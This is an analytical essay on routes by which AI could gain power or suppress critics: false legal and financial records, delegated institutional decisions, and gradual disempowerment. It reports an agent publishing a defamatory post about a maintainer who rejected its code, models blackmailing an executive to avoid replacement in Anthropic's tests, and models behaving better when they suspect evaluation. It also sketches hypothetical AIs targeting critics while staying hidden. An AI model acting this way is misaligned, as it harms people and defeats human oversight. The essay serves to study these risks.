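An AI agent has already attacked someone's reputation publicly. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated about his insecurities, using information it found online about his past work. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to write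 the post, but had given it a combative personality.

This case is closer to the argument's fourth premise than the court and welfare cases are, because an agent was the immediate cause. But the attack failed. Shambaugh replied under his own name, the project did not accept the change, and many more people heard about the agent's behaviour than would have heard about the rejected code. An attack that readers could not trace to an AI might have done more damage, particularly to someone with a smaller audience.

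A campaign can also make up for poor-quality messages by sending many of them. Schneier describes a 2017 public consultation by the US Federal Communications Commission that received 22 million comments, perhaps half of them under stolen identities. Many were crude enough for investigators to identify as fakes, and today's language models could write more varied ones. Flooding a consultation makes everyone harder to hear, but it does not necessarily discredit a particular person.

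A false arrest can hurt someone's reputation more than an insult can. Williams lost her job because of hers, and five years later she still worries about attracting the attention of the police. Legal pressure may therefore also create reputational and financial pressure, so an AI would not need access to every system a person depends on. This makes the second premise more plausible than it seems when each kind of record is considered separately.

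### Medical care

Insurers' software already influences which treatments Americans receive. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes how private insurers use algorithms to approve or refuse care, including for about 30 million people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans. A new federal programme also pays companies that use AI to reject treatment requests it classifies as wasteful. The programme began as a six-state trial covering a limited set of services, with a clinician reviewing each refusal.

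Schneier and Sanders regard insurers' use of AI to refuse payment for care as a policy choice. The same software could approve necessary treatment faster, and insurers refused claims long before they had AI. So these refusals are evidence that software can affect someone's health, but not that an AI has singled anyone out.

Medical pressure is the least practical of the four kinds for most targets. At any given moment, most people who might lead an opposition are not waiting for an insurer to approve treatment. When they are ill, a doctor can check their medical record by examining them, while a police officer cannot so easily check the claims behind a warrant. Public figures often have several doctors and can pay for treatment that an insurer refuses. These protections would weaken if software diagnosed and prescribed without a doctor, but the patient would still know that something was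 wrong.

The court and welfare cases contain better evidence of harm to health. The Horizon inquiry heard from at least 59 people who had contemplated suicide, 10 of whom had attempted it, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, also thought there was a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to the suicides of 13 people. The harm came from accusations, debts and years of disbelief, without anyone tampering with medical records.

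### Could an AI arrange it, and would it?

Accidents show that false records hurt people, but using them against a chosen opponent would be harder. Unlike a software fault, which can affect anyone, an AI would have to target a particular person and make the false record agree with whatever courts, banks and employers held about the same events. It would also have to hide the change from investigators who might have a copy of the system from the day before. Agents at OpenAI have entered systems they should not have, including an Australian Medicare portal, but entering a system is much easier than falsifying its records without anyone noticing for months.

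Schneier suggests a subtler possibility, in which an AI breaks no rules. He extends the word "hack" to anything that follows a system's rules while defeating their purpose, such as exploiting a tax loophole. By one estimate, US companies avoided nearly $200 billion of American tax in 2017, mostly through loopholes that lawyers and accountants had found. An AI might find similar gaps in legal or financial procedures far faster than people do, and it would have no forged records to hide if it used them.

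But officials can respond to such tricks. Late in 2017, some Americans tried to avoid a new limit on tax deductions by paying the next year's property taxes early. The tax authority ruled before the year ended that this mostly wouldn't work. A lawful manoeuvre against a critic also usually needs a named person or company to make the complaint, which gives the critic somebody to investigate.

There is also experimental evidence on whether an AI would want to pressure a person. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in fictional offices. In the best-known experiment, a model managed a company's email and had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the model that afternoon. The model could send messages, and nobody had told it to threaten anyone.

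Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. An explicit instruction not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it. Many models blackmailed the executive after writing in their reasoning that doing so was unethical.

The experiment was highly artificial. The researchers left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and made the connection between the affair and the deadline hard to miss by putting them close together in a small number of emails. A real office would have thousands of irrelevant messages and several people to whom an AI could object. Some models also suspected they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it stated that it was being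 evaluated. If those statements reflect what drove its behaviour, tests that a model recognises could greatly understate how often it would blackmail someone in a real situation.

Anthropic has since reported that none of its newer models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, blackmailed anyone in this test. This is progress, but the scenario is now well known, and a model may behave well because it has learned about the scenario or can tell that it is being tested. The results also don't show how other companies' models would behave.

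The experiment supports the claim that some AI systems would put pressure on a person who stood in their way, but it is not evidence that they could do it secretly through public records. The model had a true secret and an email account, and it had to tell its victim what it wanted. A blackmailed executive knows that the AI is hostile and can warn colleagues, though doing so may be embarrassing, while a person named in a false arrest warrant might never suspect an AI.

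### Getting redress in time

The time needed to correct a false record ranges from minutes to years. The clerk in Alabama took minutes, and Spruill took hours on each occasion. Williams and Lipps spent about six months in jail. Robodebt continued for three years after public criticism became heavy. Some people the Post Office prosecuted from 2000 onward waited until the end of 2020 or later for a court to quash their convictions, and Parliament quashed many others by legislation in 2024.

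Compensation takes even longer. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that about £1,666 million has been paid to more than 13,300 claimants, and that over 1,300 claims to the largest scheme are still being assessed. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* (Williams, 2025), the inquiry's chair complained of "egregious delays" and said that perhaps 300 or more people had been waiting for five years. A year later, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) reported that the remaining five volumes of the inquiry's report were still months from completion. Police were waiting for those volumes before recommending criminal charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

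On 23 June 2026, an Australian court approved a further A$475 million for Robodebt's victims, more than six years after the government abandoned the method, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. People harmed by other automated systems sometimes get nothing. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, partly because of facial recognition. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

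These delays support the fifth premise less than they appear to, because an opponent of an AI needs freedom and an audience more than prompt compensation. The Post Office's victims had not got their money back when they defeated it in court, and many had lost their homes or businesses. Their campaign took ten years, which would be far too slow against an AI that was gaining power quickly, but false convictions and debts did not stop them from organising it.

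Most of them were also people whom officials found easy to ignore. If the police arrested a senator or the head of a national laboratory on an old warrant, lawyers and journalists would ask questions within hours. On the other hand, false records that nobody corrected do not appear in any inquiry's report, so the real delays may be longer on average than the documented ones.

Access to original documents and independent records helped people correct some errors quickly. In Alabama, the Coffee County police wanted to see the warrant itself, and the Dale County clerk could check a paper file and telephone a court that kept its own records. Lipps's bank, which had no connection with the police or their software, had evidence of where she had been. To prevent correction, an AI would have to falsify each of these sources or stop people from consulting them. But independent records help only when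 someone checks them, and Lipps's existed the whole time she was in jail.

As institutions give up paper and connect their databases, one error can reach more of them, and there may be fewer other records to check it against. Officials' discretion is also an uncertain protection. A sceptical clerk can stop a wrongful arrest, but Post Office managers used their discretion to protect the software. Rules that require a second kind of evidence are more dependable. Since settling a lawsuit over an earlier wrongful arrest, Detroit's police department no longer lets officers request a warrant based only on facial recognition and a photo line-up. Indiana law includes a similar protection.

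The length of delay an AI would need depends on how fast it is gaining power. Keeping a critic in jail for six months, as happened to Williams and Lipps, would gain it little if its robots doubled in number every year, but a great deal if they doubled every month. Targeted pressure is therefore much more useful to an AI that is already growing fast, though such an AI also needs it less.

### A dozen critics or a hostile state

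The first premise, that only a limited number of people could organise effective opposition, is most believable early on. If an AI has begun to deceive its developers, and only a dozen people have seen the evidence or could understand it, discrediting or distracting a few of them might delay the discovery. The AI would probably not need to target all twelve, since the others might become more cautious.

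Even with a dozen targets, the AI would run a considerable risk of exposure. Suppose that each target has a 90% chance of mistaking the harm for bad luck or a software fault, and a 10% chance of exposing the cause. If these chances are independent, the probability that all twelve cases stay hidden is 0.9^12, or about 28%. For 100 targets, it is about 1 in 38,000. If the AI were much more careful and each case had a 99% chance of staying hidden, the probability that all of them did would be about 89% for 12 targets, 37% for 100, and almost zero for 1,000. These figures understate the AI's risk, because investigators who found one falsified record would re-examine the others.

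A cluster of misfortunes among critics would itself look suspicious. If false arrests, frozen accounts and the like affected 1% of people each year at random, the chance that three or more of a particular dozen critics would suffer in the same year would be about 1 in 5,000. Such a cluster would justify an investigation but would not be proof, because a large country has thousands of groups of campaigners and one of them might have such a year by chance. Common software errors would make an attack harder to recognise, and people might dismiss the critics' suspicions as paranoia. An investigation would depend on a newspaper, a court or a foreign government taking the pattern seriously.

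Such pressure would probably work less well against a state, which can replace the people it loses. If a defence minister is jailed or disgraced, a deputy takes over, and the armed forces keep their orders, weapons and communications. Each state's courts and banks also keep their own records, so a false warrant in an American database has no force in China. One participant in the forum discussion thought that individuals were unlikely to rebel, but that large nuclear powers might resist if they saw an AI taking over other countries. The participant compared these powers to the Allies in the Second World War, in contrast to the lone resistance leader of the *Terminator* films.

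A hostile government could also respond in ways that an individual cannot, such as cutting network connections, seizing or bombing data centres, and using paper again for its most important decisions. Pressure on individuals might still influence which ministers it had and how long they took to agree, which could be useful if the government was divided and a few votes would decide the matter. But disabling a state this way would require pressuring hundreds or thousands of officials, including specialists in detecting foreign interference, and the chance of staying hidden would be negligible.

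Another participant replied that a country could not easily turn against AI, because countries that kept using it would outcompete those that stopped. On this view, governments and companies would leave AI in charge of their decisions because it made good ones, and would be reluctant to remove it even when critics had a strong case. The AI would then have little reason to use methods such as forged warrants against its critics.

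## Gaining power through institutions that hand over decisions

An AI whose decisions made people richer might never need to attack anyone. In the same forum discussion, a participant imagined a secretive hedge fund run by an AI. The fund buys shares in companies and votes to let AI make more of their decisions. The companies do better, their share prices rise, and the fund uses its profits to buy more companies. The participant doubted that any lawmaker would try to stop companies from becoming more competitive.

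Most people involved would have good reasons to cooperate. Shareholders who sell to the fund get a good price, those who keep their shares gain too, and customers may get cheaper products. Managers who lose authority might object, but shareholders can replace them. The law would be a small obstacle. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to be human, but a human director can follow an AI's advice nearly every time. The Chinese games company NetDragon has appointed an AI as a chief executive, and another participant pointed out that this caused no widespread outcry. People may have taken it for a publicity stunt, though, and they might react differently to an AI with real authority.

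The fund would need a long time to own a large share of the world's companies unless its returns were extraordinarily high. Suppose all listed companies are worth a total of $130 trillion and grow in value by 7% a year. A fund that started with $100 billion and grew by 30% a year would take about 33 years to own half of them. Very few investors have kept up that rate for long. If the fund doubled every year, it would take about ten years.

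Other investors would also copy the fund, reducing its profits but spreading the practice that made them possible. Companies everywhere might then leave their decisions to AI without any single AI controlling them all. The AI systems could amount to one power or thousands, depending on whether they were copies of one model and whether they cooperated.

In the early years, investors could take their money out of the fund, and shareholders could vote to bring back human managers. The example becomes a takeover only if they lose these options, perhaps because nobody still at the companies knows how to run them.

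### The rising tide

Another participant thought that an AI wouldn't need to be secretive. If it could design a data centre that robots maintain, human companies would willingly buy and sell it, and would help with whatever the machines could not yet do. The machine part of the economy would grow faster than the human part, until it could outbid people for land, security services, media influence and lobbyists. The people who had to move might feel more like tenants evicted by a powerful landlord than like victims of a war.

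The post *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* gives a fuller version. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI will advance slowly as many organisations share ideas. Hanson thinks humans could still thrive in such a world if they own a lot of resources and property rights protect those resources. The post replies that property rights fail when someone else could use the property much more efficiently. For example, farmers took land from nomads by force, and English landowners enclosed fields and commons that villagers had long farmed and grazed.

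Hanson answers that AIs would respect human property because taking it would set a precedent for taking each other's. The post counters that AIs would gain much less from robbing each other, since they can share improvements that humans can't adopt. This is only partly convincing, because two equally efficient AIs might still want the same land. But the precedent might not worry them if they could easily tell human owners from machine owners. English landowners, for example, enclosed the commons without making their own estates less secure.

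People could lose influence this way while getting richer. If machine-run firms made up 1% of the economy and grew by 30% a year while everything else grew by 2%, they would make up more than half of the economy after about 19 years. By then, the human-run part would have grown by 46%. If the machine-run part doubled every year instead, it would pass half in about seven years.

Two participants in another discussion disagreed about what to conclude from the enclosures. One pointed out that England led the Industrial Revolution in the century after Parliament enclosed land most aggressively, from about 1760 to 1830, and that living standards eventually rose for every class. The other replied that this was little comfort to the villagers, who lost their way of life and mostly stayed poor until they died.

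The comparison is too optimistic about labour. Villagers who lost their land could still sell their labour, and factories came to need it. If machines did all work more cheaply, people who lost their property would have nothing left to sell. The comparison is also too pessimistic about politics, because most adults in today's democracies can vote, whereas few of those villagers could vote for the Parliament that passed the enclosure acts.

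The rising-tide account also depends on who owns the machines. If people own the firms that outbid everyone else, the result is a human elite with very good technology, as one critic of the enclosure comparison objected. To become the landlords themselves, the machines would have to control what they earn. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop listed in the *‘tech economics’ directory* on gwern.net, may be a small example. It calls itself the city's first AI-owned boutique, but its human backers, landlord or city government could take away almost anything such a shop owns.

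### Three accounts of how people lose control

Three longer works describe how institutions might stop answering to people. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contains two stories, one about badly chosen targets and one about AI systems that seek influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that societies serve human interests largely because they need human work, and that AI could end this need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about people who use AI to seize a state.

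| Account | Who ends up in control | Does any AI intend it? | Why the usual checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, first story | Nobody in particular | No | Voters, investors and officials see figures that look good but no longer mean much |
| *What failure looks like*, second story | AI systems that seek influence | Yes, though they need no common plan at first | Automated police forces, offices and armies stop obeying |
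| Kulveit and colleagues | Nobody in particular | None has to | States and firms no longer need people's work, taxes or military service |
| Forethought | One person or a small group | Not necessarily; the plotters are human | Loyal AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused |

Christiano's first story starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn to persuade voters by trying thousands of messages and counting the results, but it cannot learn this way to help them work out which candidate would make society better. In the story, as AI gets more powerful, institutions become very good at hitting their targets but worse at achieving the purposes those targets were meant to serve. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies make profits by manipulating their customers.

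For a while people notice these problems and choose better targets. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, which then pursues measurable targets of its own. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but others can reasonably disagree because most people are getting richer. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control.

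In the second story, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training because good performance would gain them influence. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. They behave helpfully until people could no longer recover if much of their automation failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then triggers such a failure. It might also happen quietly. Military leaders might give an order, find that nobody carries it out, and discover that their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

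In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the change. Once they have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other workforce, and the AI employees together are powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if no AI seeks power. They distinguish the influence people exercise deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because institutions depend on them. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need people to staff their security services. If AI did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, much as some states rely on oil revenue and are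 less responsive to their citizens. Ordinary people might find courts less useful as AI drafted and interpreted laws too complicated for them to follow.

Trying to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can buy what they need. But they now depend on the government for their income, and the government no longer needs their taxes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents contributing, which makes it hard to prevent by finding a culprit.

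Governments look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway has remained democratic despite its large oil revenues. These examples suggest that votes can protect people who have no economic leverage, at least in a country with strong institutions. But neither is a good test of a society where almost nobody has such leverage, or where machines could put down any protest.

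In Forethought's account, particular people seize power, most likely leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officials. A coup today needs soldiers who will obey and civil servants who will keep working afterwards, but AI could replace both. A head of state might demand military robots that put presidential orders above the law. The head of an AI company might secretly make one generation of AI systems personally loyal and have it build the same loyalty into the next, until loyal systems ended up in the army. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces did not intervene.

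A successful coup of this kind would leave a human in charge, so it would not be an AI takeover as defined here. It could become one if the AI systems had only pretended to be loyal, since they might let the coup succeed and then remove its leader. Forethought recommends defences such as auditing systems for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These might stop a plot, but they would do little about the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which everyone may be obeying the law.

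### Could anyone refuse?

Competition is the usual explanation for why people would keep handing over decisions even if they could see where this was leading. A company that has a person approve every decision acts more slowly than its rivals and may lose customers and investors to them. Consumers face a similar problem. One participant in the forum discussion observed that workers could put every AI company out of business tomorrow by buying only goods made without AI, but each would save money by buying the cheaper AI-made product.

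Countries face this pressure too. *What failure looks like* predicts that some states will "put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano has also pointed out that people who reject every plan they don't understand give up whatever those plans would have achieved. He thinks competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem.

The argument works only if AI does much better without human approval than with it. Many companies now keep people involved because the rest of the company was designed around them. *no humans need apply* explains that firms rarely close a department when a model improves. Instead, they add the AI to their existing procedures and have employees check its output. This slows the handover, though perhaps not for long. The same essay predicts that fewer students will enter fields that AI might take over, and that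 fewer employers will train them. Companies could then run out of people who know enough to check the AI's work, without ever deciding to stop checking it.

A country that refuses to hand over decisions to AI might remain secure even if refusing slows its growth. Suppose its economy starts out the same size as a rival's and grows by 2% a year, while the rival's grows by 5%. After 20 years the rival's economy will be about 1.8 times as large, and many countries live safely beside neighbours with far larger advantages. If the rival's economy grows by 30% a year instead, it will be about eleven times as large after only ten years. Nuclear weapons might protect the poorer country even then, since a state does not need to match its enemy's economy to deter an invasion, but they would protect it less well if the rival's AI could find its submarines or disable its missiles. The claim that states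 can't opt out is therefore much stronger if growth is explosive than if it is gradual, as it is in most of these accounts.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control how companies there use AI. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, which would let some governments learn from others' mistakes. But if any of the three could dominate the others after losing control, all three would have to avoid losing it.

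Another reply is that markets and regulators would shut out any AI that became too dominant. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars. Another answered that the world would permanently close its stock markets before tolerating this, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to sign for them in person, on paper. Closing the markets would be very expensive, but governments have less drastic options, such as breaking up the AI's fund or limiting what it may own.

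This answer works well against the secretive hedge fund, which would have to disclose large holdings in many countries and would attract attention long before it owned half of anything. It works less well against the rising tide, where no company needs to be dominant, because a competition authority looks for one firm with too much power over a market. If 10,000 competing firms all follow the advice of AI systems, the authority may conclude that the market is healthy. A third reader of that discussion found an AI shipping company more worrying than a trading AI, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. Governments would also find it harder to shut down, because people would notice when shops ran empty.

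People might also fight back once AI began to harm them. Jedlička mainly objects that the gradual accounts treat people as onlookers. In Kulveit and colleagues' model, each loss of influence leads to further losses, but angry people could counteract this. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already used strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

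The historical examples are evidence that people will resist, but not that they will succeed. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Their strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and many people are benefiting.

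Christiano adds that good management could make a timely reaction less likely. If engineers fix every small failure promptly, the public may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten people into acting. But Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. People who fear losing their jobs in five years may vote, strike or riot now.

### Who makes the decisions in 2026

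AI companies have gone further than most institutions in delegating their own work. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a letter that the British government's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister on 29 November. According to the letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The institute also warned that nobody knows how to ensure a model consistently does what its developers intend. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI work the company uses, not how many decisions it leaves to AI. Still, a company that replaced its agents with people at those prices would need far more researchers than it has.

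Governments tend to keep a person in the process. In the US government's trial of AI screening for treatment requests, for example, a clinician reviews each refusal. How much this protects patients depends on how much time the clinician has for each case and what happens to clinicians who often disagree with the software.

AI's role is also uncertain in the deadliest example, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes how Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault,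 according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but that he said a human makes the final decision. Even if that is true, it may tell us little about who was really deciding. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work equally, each would have about 29 minutes per target, which may or may not be enough to check whether a building was still a military site. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab is evidence that armed forces use AI in decisions about whom to kill, but not that AI caused these deaths. Nobody has suggested that an AI gained any power from them.

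Several governments have since promised that humans will keep making such decisions. On 20 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports a more practical agreement from September 2026, under which the two countries will set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

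Bessent's wording would permit a war that a president orders and machines then fight. If Amodei is right that a human was involved in every strike on Iran, it would also permit those strikes, including the one on the school. The agreement is still some evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, since the two strongest rivals in AI each accepted a limit, at least in words. But Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, so the pressure to delegate everything else remains.

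Britain's proposal covers more than the armed forces. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four principles. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good rather than harm.

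Whether a human can step in is a better test of control than whether one is present, because a person who can only approve the machine's recommendations does not control it. But the AI Security Institute's letter implies that nobody can yet guarantee the first principle. The compact is also aimed mainly at developers. A ministry or a bank could use a safe, well-tested model, obey every rule and still lose the ability to make decisions without it.

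### Does this need an intelligence explosion?

Institutions could hand over their decisions without an intelligence explosion. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI improves steadily until it can replace people in most jobs, and the rising-tide post explicitly supposes that progress is slow. If either is right, humans could lose control even if no intelligence explosion happens. These accounts therefore describe an alternative to the standard story more than a version of it without nanotechnology.

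The two processes could still help each other. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a very successful trading AI could bring about an intelligence explosion by hiring people to improve it. Its profits would pay for research, and the improved software would earn more money for further research. At first, progress would be no faster than human researchers could make it, but the AI could replace them as it improved.

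Handing over decisions would matter most to an intelligence explosion that needed new chip factories, power stations and robots. Building these requires land, money, permits and the cooperation of suppliers, which governments and banks might provide much sooner if they followed AI advice. An explosion driven by a software feedback loop would need little of this.

A fast software loop might make the gradual accounts obsolete. Governments take years to change how they buy software, and on the more explosive estimates AI progress would speed up tenfold sooner than that. Forethought thinks this would make a coup more likely, because the leading AI company could pull far ahead of its rivals while a few people controlled its best systems. Christiano says that the faster AI improves, the less likely it is that many institutions will adopt it first, but he expects basically the same problems to arise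 inside an AI laboratory. The laboratory would then hand over its own decisions, perhaps before most governments had handed over any important ones.

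## The objection that these routes are film plots a fast system would not need

Critics who call the institutional route a film plot make two complaints. The first is that if AI progress can outrun governments, an AI would seem to waste time by spending months winning over banks and ministries. The second is that a plan relying on forged warrants, obedient police and distracted journalists has many parts, and each part adds a chance of failure. Either complaint could be right without the other. A slowly improving AI might find such a plan too complicated, and a fast one might ignore the courts even if it could easily manipulate them.

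### Which details are burdensome?

In a 2013 debate on the forum LessWrong, a materials researcher posting as leplen made the complaint about implausible stories against nanotechnology. In *For FAI*, leplen thought that writers on AI risk had added molecular machines as "burdensome details" to make the future sound more plausible. A takeover using nanotechnology can't be more likely than a takeover by any means, but the extra detail can make it feel more likely. leplen was sure that an AI smarter than people could take control by "less magical means", such as manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies, and that it would out-plan human opponents much as computers beat them at chess.

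The chess comparison is a little too simple, because in chess the whole board is visible and every rule is known, while someone rigging an election has to guess what thousands of people know and what they will do about it.

Some readers agreed with leplen, but one thought that an AI was about as likely to use conventional politics as to paint the Moon yellow. Another called the argument "extremely human-parochial". This reader said that very few possible minds would care about people except as raw material. Human minds also specialize in manipulating other humans, so politics seems easier to us than building machines.

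leplen answered that an AI needn't want to rule people in order to deal with them. People control many of the resources that a "young" AI would need, and getting those resources from them might be its easiest route to power, even if all it wanted was to fill the universe with paperclips. Someone else pointed out that corn gets farmers to kill its parasites without having any mind at all. Farmers do this because they want the corn, which is also roughly why shareholders might protect a profitable AI.

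The charge of parochialism is a fair warning that politics may be harder for an AI than it looks to a person. But leplen also expected an AI programmed by humans to think more like a human than most possible minds would. Developments since 2013 support this, as today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which contains far more about persuading people than about placing atoms.

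Another reader gave a version of Yudkowsky's lower-bound defence, in which nanotechnology is only an example of what an AI could do. Defenders of the institutional route can say the same about forged warrants. An improbable example doesn't refute either side's general claim, but each side still has to show that its claim is likely.

### Stories with heroes in them

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's biological examples, readers suggested that he talk about engineered pandemics, because they require less new technology. He objected that a pandemic would leave an AI without manufacturing. He also feared that people would start thinking about "Hollywood movie plots" in which the heroes defeat the disease and hunt down the AI's hiding place, whereas in real life, he said, "you just fall over dead".

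One reader had told fewer than ten people about a hypothetical pandemic in which the AI controls a scarce medicine and uses it to keep a small human workforce. This seemed to sound less like science fiction to them than nanotechnology did. Another reader remarked that microscopic machines also remind some people of films.

They were mostly discussing how to persuade people, which doesn't show which route would work. But a countermeasure an audience thinks of may be a real obstacle. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would not adopt a plan so stupid that people today could foresee its failure. That is reasonable as an assumption about how it would choose between plans, but it doesn't guarantee that a good plan exists. If every police force required a paper warrant, even a brilliant AI would have to produce one or try something else.

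Timothy B. Lee makes the same charge against the intelligence explosion in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024). He starts with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which about six mathematicians build Turing's wartime code-breaking machine and one idea in a bar makes it work. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and refined their methods over months. Lee thinks Bostrom simplifies AI in the same way, with one moment that changes everything and one machine that ends up in control. He doesn't object to science fiction itself, since self-driving cars were science fiction a generation ago.

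Lee's evidence came from Meta's Llama 3.1, a leading model at the time. AI was already helping to build AI, since Meta reported more than 30 uses of its earlier models to filter or write training data. But the number of people Meta credited also grew, from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. Lee expected AI to write perhaps 80–95% of the code for new models within a few years, without any clear moment when it took over from people. Judging by Anthropic's coding figures, this prediction has held up well.

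Lee also argued that even a complete handover wouldn't necessarily bring a sudden jump in productivity, because AI would already be doing most of the work. This is less convincing. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If people still do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. If they do 1%, the limit is a hundred times, and if they do none, they no longer limit it. One of Lee's readers similarly said that self-improvement takes over only when the last few human bottlenecks are gone. A gradual handover could therefore end in a sudden acceleration, unless something else, such as a chip shortage, held it back.

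Lee also argues that there will be many superintelligent systems, because companies get the most from a model by running many copies for different customers. Someone who suspected a takeover could ask their own AI for help. This would make secrecy harder both for an AI designing molecules and for one corrupting court records. But copies of one model might have the same faulty goals, and good advice is of limited use to someone who doesn't control the machines.

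People have compared nanotechnology, pandemics, political manipulation and fast self-improvement to films, each time with some reason, so the comparison can't help anyone choose between them.

### Many steps and many routes

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a forum post, explains why the same danger can seem remote or likely depending on how someone breaks it into conditions. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires all of several conditions, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI is conjunctive. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

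Arguments about takeover combine the two, because each route is a chain of steps and there may be many routes. Bostrom sets out Yudkowsky's route from proteins to nanotechnology in five steps. Suppose each step has a 60% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all five work is

0.6^5 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. Each step is more likely than not, which is why such a story can be convincing as one reads it. A five-step plan involving courts and banks would have the same weakness.

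Now suppose that an AI has ten such routes, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.078)^10 ≈ 0.55

So a person who rejects every story individually could still have to accept that takeover is more likely than not.

Readers of *For FAI* argued about how far this reasoning can go. One suggested that an AI might use a computer's hard drive to assemble machinery from atomic nuclei, and put the chance at nearly zero, but thought that thousands of equally strange ideas might together have a decent chance. Someone replied that this was like a financial adviser recommending a large number of lottery tickets. Both could be right, depending on how likely each idea is to work. If a thousand independent ideas each have a one in a thousand chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one works. If each has a one in a million chance, the total is 0.1%. Nobody knows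 which figure is closer for ideas that contradict known physics, so thinking of more of them doesn't help much.

### Why the routes are not independent

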